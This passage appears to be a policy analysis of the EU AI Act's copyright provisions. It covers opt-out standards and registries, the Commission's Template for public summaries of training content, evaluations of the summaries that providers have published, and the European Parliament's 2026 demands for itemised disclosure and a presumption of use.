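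In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out system as balanced but says it needs standardised, machine-readable reservations. He adds that copyright can also protect creators when a model produces output, which may be more effective than control over training. Meta paid for the research. Many rightsholders also want such standards, so the dispute is mostly about which ones developers must support.

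The Code's wording makes that dispute hard to settle. A protocol that isn't backed by a standards body needs general agreement, and the AI providers that would have to implement it take part in the talks. Peukert and Castets-Renard do not say how much agreement is enough. On 19 October 2026, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still listed "No agreed standard" among the problems with opt-outs.

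### Registries and the Copyright Knowledge Centre

A public registry would give developers one place to look for opt-outs. The EUIPO study suggests that public authorities could help run "federated databases" of opt-outs, in which separate registries, perhaps one for music and another for books, exchange information. According to the Nexa Center, the study recommends a central registry built by the EUIPO's Copyright Knowledge Centre, but the study's own summary only describes a possible role for public authorities. The study's foreword promised that the Centre would launch by the end of 2025, mainly to give rightsholders practical information and connect them with developers.

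Kluwer Copyright Blog's *TDM registry* reports on the Commission's year-long feasibility study, published in 2026, of a registry based on fingerprints. The registry would complement existing tools and be voluntary for rightsholders. A compulsory registry would be difficult because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, does not let countries make protection depend on formalities such as registration.

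The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the proposed registry would not store works, sell licences or decide who owns them. Someone else would still have to resolve competing claims to the same photograph or song. The firm's Gill Dennis nevertheless thinks a registry could make opt-outs "far more practically useful in the real world".

In *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, Keller and Posth (2026) propose a network of certified registries instead of a single database. Drawing on 18 months of running a pilot registry of public-domain works, they say creators still have no reliable way to communicate an opt-out to the companies that must respect it. Posth works for Liccium, whose fingerprint tool could benefit from such a network.

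Creative Commons also asked for an EU registry in its response to a wider Commission consultation on copyright. That consultation closed on 3 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Even a well-designed registry would help rightsholders only if developers consulted it. The Code would require signatories to consult it only if the registry's protocol became a standard or was added to the Commission's list.

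## The public summary of training content

A photographer who has opted out usually cannot tell whether a developer trained on her pictures anyway. The training-content summary that Article 53(1)(d) requires should help her find out. The EUIPO study predates the Template, so it bases its expectations of the summary on two recitals of the AI Act.

Recital 107 calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Providers should list their main data collections, such as large databases and archives, and describe their other sources in a narrative. Recital 108 adds that the AI Office will not assess the training data work by work.

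The summary describes collections of training content and rarely identifies individual works, which limits how far it can help rightsholders enforce their rights. Copyright protects individual works, so a rightsholder who wants to sue needs to know whether a particular photograph or article was used.

### What the Template asks for

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) turns the recitals into a three-part form. The form covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, and every type of content, whether or not copyright protects it.

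In the first part, the provider identifies itself, the model, the date the model reached the EU market and any existing model it modified. It also describes the types of content and the languages in the training data, and gives the latest date of collection. It only has to report the size of the data by choosing one of three ranges for each medium. For text, these are less than 1 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Two models in the middle range could therefore differ in the amount of training text by a factor of almost 10,000.

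The second part deals with sources, and the level of detail depends on where the data came from.

| Source | What the provider must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for which media | Licensors and works |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
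| Websites crawled by or for the provider | Crawlers, their purpose and behaviour, collection period, types of site, top domains | Other domains, individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it trained on prompts or on data from its other services, and which services | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Models on the market that generated it; information about any other models | The generated data |
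| Other sources, such as media the provider digitised itself | A narrative description | Individual works |

The European Commission asks for little information about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts. This reasoning makes sense for a publisher that signed a deal, but its authors may not know about the deal unless the publisher tells them.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public-dataset content used in any one medium. Providers measure size after filtering and may not split a dataset to stay below the threshold. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, it would have to name each dataset of more than 300 billion tokens. A collection of 100,000 books, at about 100,000 tokens each, comes to only 10 billion tokens, so the provider could cover it with a general description, even though such a collection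 can matter a great deal to authors.

In the third part, the provider says whether it has signed the Code and describes how it respected opt-outs, including which protocols it followed. A photographer can use this to check whether a provider reads the metadata in her pictures or only robots.txt. The provider also describes how it kept illegal content out of the training data.

The mandatory fields do not cover material that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from it. The summary will therefore reveal little about the kind of answers at issue in *Like Company v Google*.

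Providers must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market, on their own website and wherever they distribute the model. If they keep training the model with new data, they should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model reports only the data it added. For models on the market before August 2025, providers may leave out information that they cannot obtain or that would take disproportionate effort to obtain, but they must explain why.

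### How many domains a provider must list

Under the Template, providers rank the domains they crawled by how much content they took from each and list the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

| Domains crawled and used for training | Large provider lists | Small provider lists |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
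| 2 million | 200,000 | 1,000 |

Above 20,000 domains, a small company's list stops growing. With 2 million domains, it would name one in every 2,000.

MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule. The Template refers to the top 10% "of all domain names", which favours counting domains, as the table does. One could instead read the rule as covering the largest domains that together supplied 10% of the content, which might be only a few huge sites.

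Suppose a large provider crawled 2 million domains, including a national newspaper's site and the photographer's portfolio. The newspaper's site probably holds enough text to be among the 200,000 on the list. Its publisher then knows that the provider trained on something from the site, because the list includes only domains whose content went into training. The publisher can compare the crawler's name and the collection period with its server logs and the date of its opt-out, but it cannot find out which articles the provider used.

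The photographer's portfolio may be one of the 1.8 million domains that the provider can leave out, so its absence from the list doesn't show that the crawler skipped it. If she sells through a picture agency, she may find the agency's domain there, but she still won't know whether the crawler took her pictures or someone else's.

The domain list also excludes ready-made public datasets such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. A provider that took a newspaper's articles from Common Crawl would name the archive and not the newspaper. The publisher would then have to find out which edition of the archive the provider used and search it.

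The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from a domain that is not on the list, but providers can refuse.

### Dataset makers and in-house models

The EUIPO study identified two gaps in Article 53, which does not cover organisations that only compile datasets and may not cover companies that train a model purely for internal use. The Template requires some information about both groups to be published, but only when another party must include it in its own summary.

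A provider that trained on a large public dataset has to name it and, if a link is available, link to it. If another organisation copied the photographer's picture into that dataset from a fan's blog, she could search the dataset for it. The provider also has to describe, where applicable, which opt-out protocols the dataset's maker followed. But the dataset's maker owes her no information under Article 53, and she may never learn the name of a dataset that is small or private. The Code does not help her here, because its drafters dropped the checks on third-party datasets.

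If a company uses a powerful model that it never releases to generate training data for a smaller model that it sells, it must provide information about the unreleased model. This includes a general description of that model's training data, if it is known and rightsholders need it. The European Commission wants to stop companies from using synthetic data to avoid the rest of the form. Otherwise, a company could train an internal model on scraped novels, use it to generate new text, and report only that the model it sells was trained on synthetic data.

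The Template and the Code cover models that providers place on the EU market. Neither requires a company to disclose anything about a model that it keeps entirely in-house and does not use to train a released one.

### What providers have published

Large developers were slow to publish summaries. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised the release of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 without meaningful summaries. OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any in March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press.

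The first systematic review, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), came from researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla. They divided the Template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider had given its name, and scored each one 1, 0.5 or 0. They then averaged the scores into two grades, giving more weight to the important checks. The transparency grade reflects how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and the usefulness grade reflects how easily people can find and understand it.

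In January 2026, they found four published summaries and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

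Microsoft's document was sparse and left out whole sections. When asked whether it had used public data, the company replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

These grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, not whether it trained lawfully, and outside reviewers cannot compare the answers with the actual data. The form asks very little about licensed content, so Bria AI, which reported using nothing else, could score well with few details. Blankvoort and colleagues also treated optional fields as mandatory to reward extra disclosure, so a provider can lose marks without breaking the law. One person scored each document, and a second checked those scores rather than grading independently.

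AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the Trinity group had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Most received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the Template explicitly calls for them. Most providers mentioned well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website owners could not block them by name.

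The group's running tally, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI have each published at least one, but none of their graded summaries scores above C+ on either measure. All six summaries graded A or A+ for transparency come from European developers (Pleias, OpenLLM France, the Swiss AI Initiative and Aleph Alpha). In August, the group had found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. The tally now also includes summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

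The tally also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but have none. That number is less certain, because the Template allows one summary to cover several models if the contents would be identical. Fourteen of the 46 are from Google, which has used a single document for a whole family of models. The AI Accountability Lab calls its analysis preliminary.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* names the company's crawler, GPTBot, but its answer about private datasets from third parties reveals little. OpenAI describes this data only as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts" and says that it complied with applicable laws. The Template calls for a description of the nature of such data, for example whether copyright protects it, and its languages where applicable, but OpenAI gives neither.

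Missing summaries were one reason for the AI Office's formal requests in August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not replying.

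### How much detail is enough

Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Developers fear that competitors could copy their choice and mix of sources. Rightsholders want itemised lists because they cannot enforce their rights without knowing which works a developer used. When the AI Office presented its first proposals for the form, Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* called it another key battleground between developers and rightsholders.

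The European Commission describes the result as a "common minimal baseline", which providers may exceed. In its view, a list of individual works would go beyond the "summary" that Article 53 requires. It asks for specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights, and lets providers keep secret the exact mix of sources and how they select data.

The wording of the Act supports the Commission's position on lists of works. It doesn't justify the 10% limit on the domain list, since a complete list of domains would still only summarise the pages on them. The Commission relies on trade secrets to justify that limit. Website operators can already see in their logs which identifiable crawlers have visited, but a provider's competitors can't see which other sites those crawlers visited, so a full list would give them new information.

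The think tank Open Future had proposed its own version of the form. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomes the coverage of all training stages but complains that the Commission replaced exact figures with broad ranges for the size and composition of datasets.

More detail may not be enough by itself. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares disclosure rules to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers pay too little attention to research on which disclosures work. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) objects that a list of sources leaves out the practices, standards and reasons behind a developer's choices. That omission is a serious problem for someone studying bias in a model, but less so for a photographer who mainly needs to know whether the developer used her picture.

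### Parliament's demands

The European Parliament largely took the rightsholders' side in its resolution of 10 March 2026, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. The resolution cites the EUIPO study among its background documents, though this does not show that the study inspired any particular demand.

In the recitals, Parliament calls for "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content" used for training. It wants similar transparency about content that AI systems retrieve while answering questions, and it wants transparency from companies that deploy AI systems as well as from model providers. It also says that merely naming the third-party content a company used does not reveal a trade secret. Its request to the Commission in paragraph 12 is milder. There it recommends further work on the Template and accepts that records of crawling may need some confidentiality.

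An itemised list of copyrighted works would be difficult to produce. Copyright arises without registration, so a developer with several billion images has no complete database in which to look up which ones are protected and who owns them. It could more easily publish the web address of every file, but a photographer checking for her picture would then have to know where other people had posted it.

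Parliament also wants a presumption of use. At present, the photographer generally has to prove that a developer used her picture. Under the proposal, if the developer had not fully met its transparency duties, a court would assume that the developer had used the picture unless it proved otherwise. If the photographer won, the developer would pay her reasonable legal costs. The developer could presumably still argue that the TDM exception allowed the use, but developers would have a stronger reason to disclose their sources.

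Parliament suggests that the EUIPO could receive detailed information about training content and notify rightsholders when a developer has used their work. This could ease the conflict over trade secrets, because developers could give the EUIPO information without revealing it to competitors. Members of the European Parliament also want the agency to manage a list of opt-outs and support voluntary licensing in each sector. These proposals go much further than the EUIPO study, which suggested a role for public authorities in opt-out databases.

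The resolution is not law. Parliament can ask the Commission to propose legislation but cannot normally propose it itself. The Commission can revise the Template without a new law, and the explanatory notice provides for reviews of the Template. But if an itemised list goes beyond a "summary", as the Commission believes, requiring one would mean amending the AI Act. A presumption of use would also need legislation.

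The Commission gathered further views in the copyright consultation that closed on 3 November 2026. The responses do not bind the Commission, and any legislation it proposes would need the agreement of Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council.
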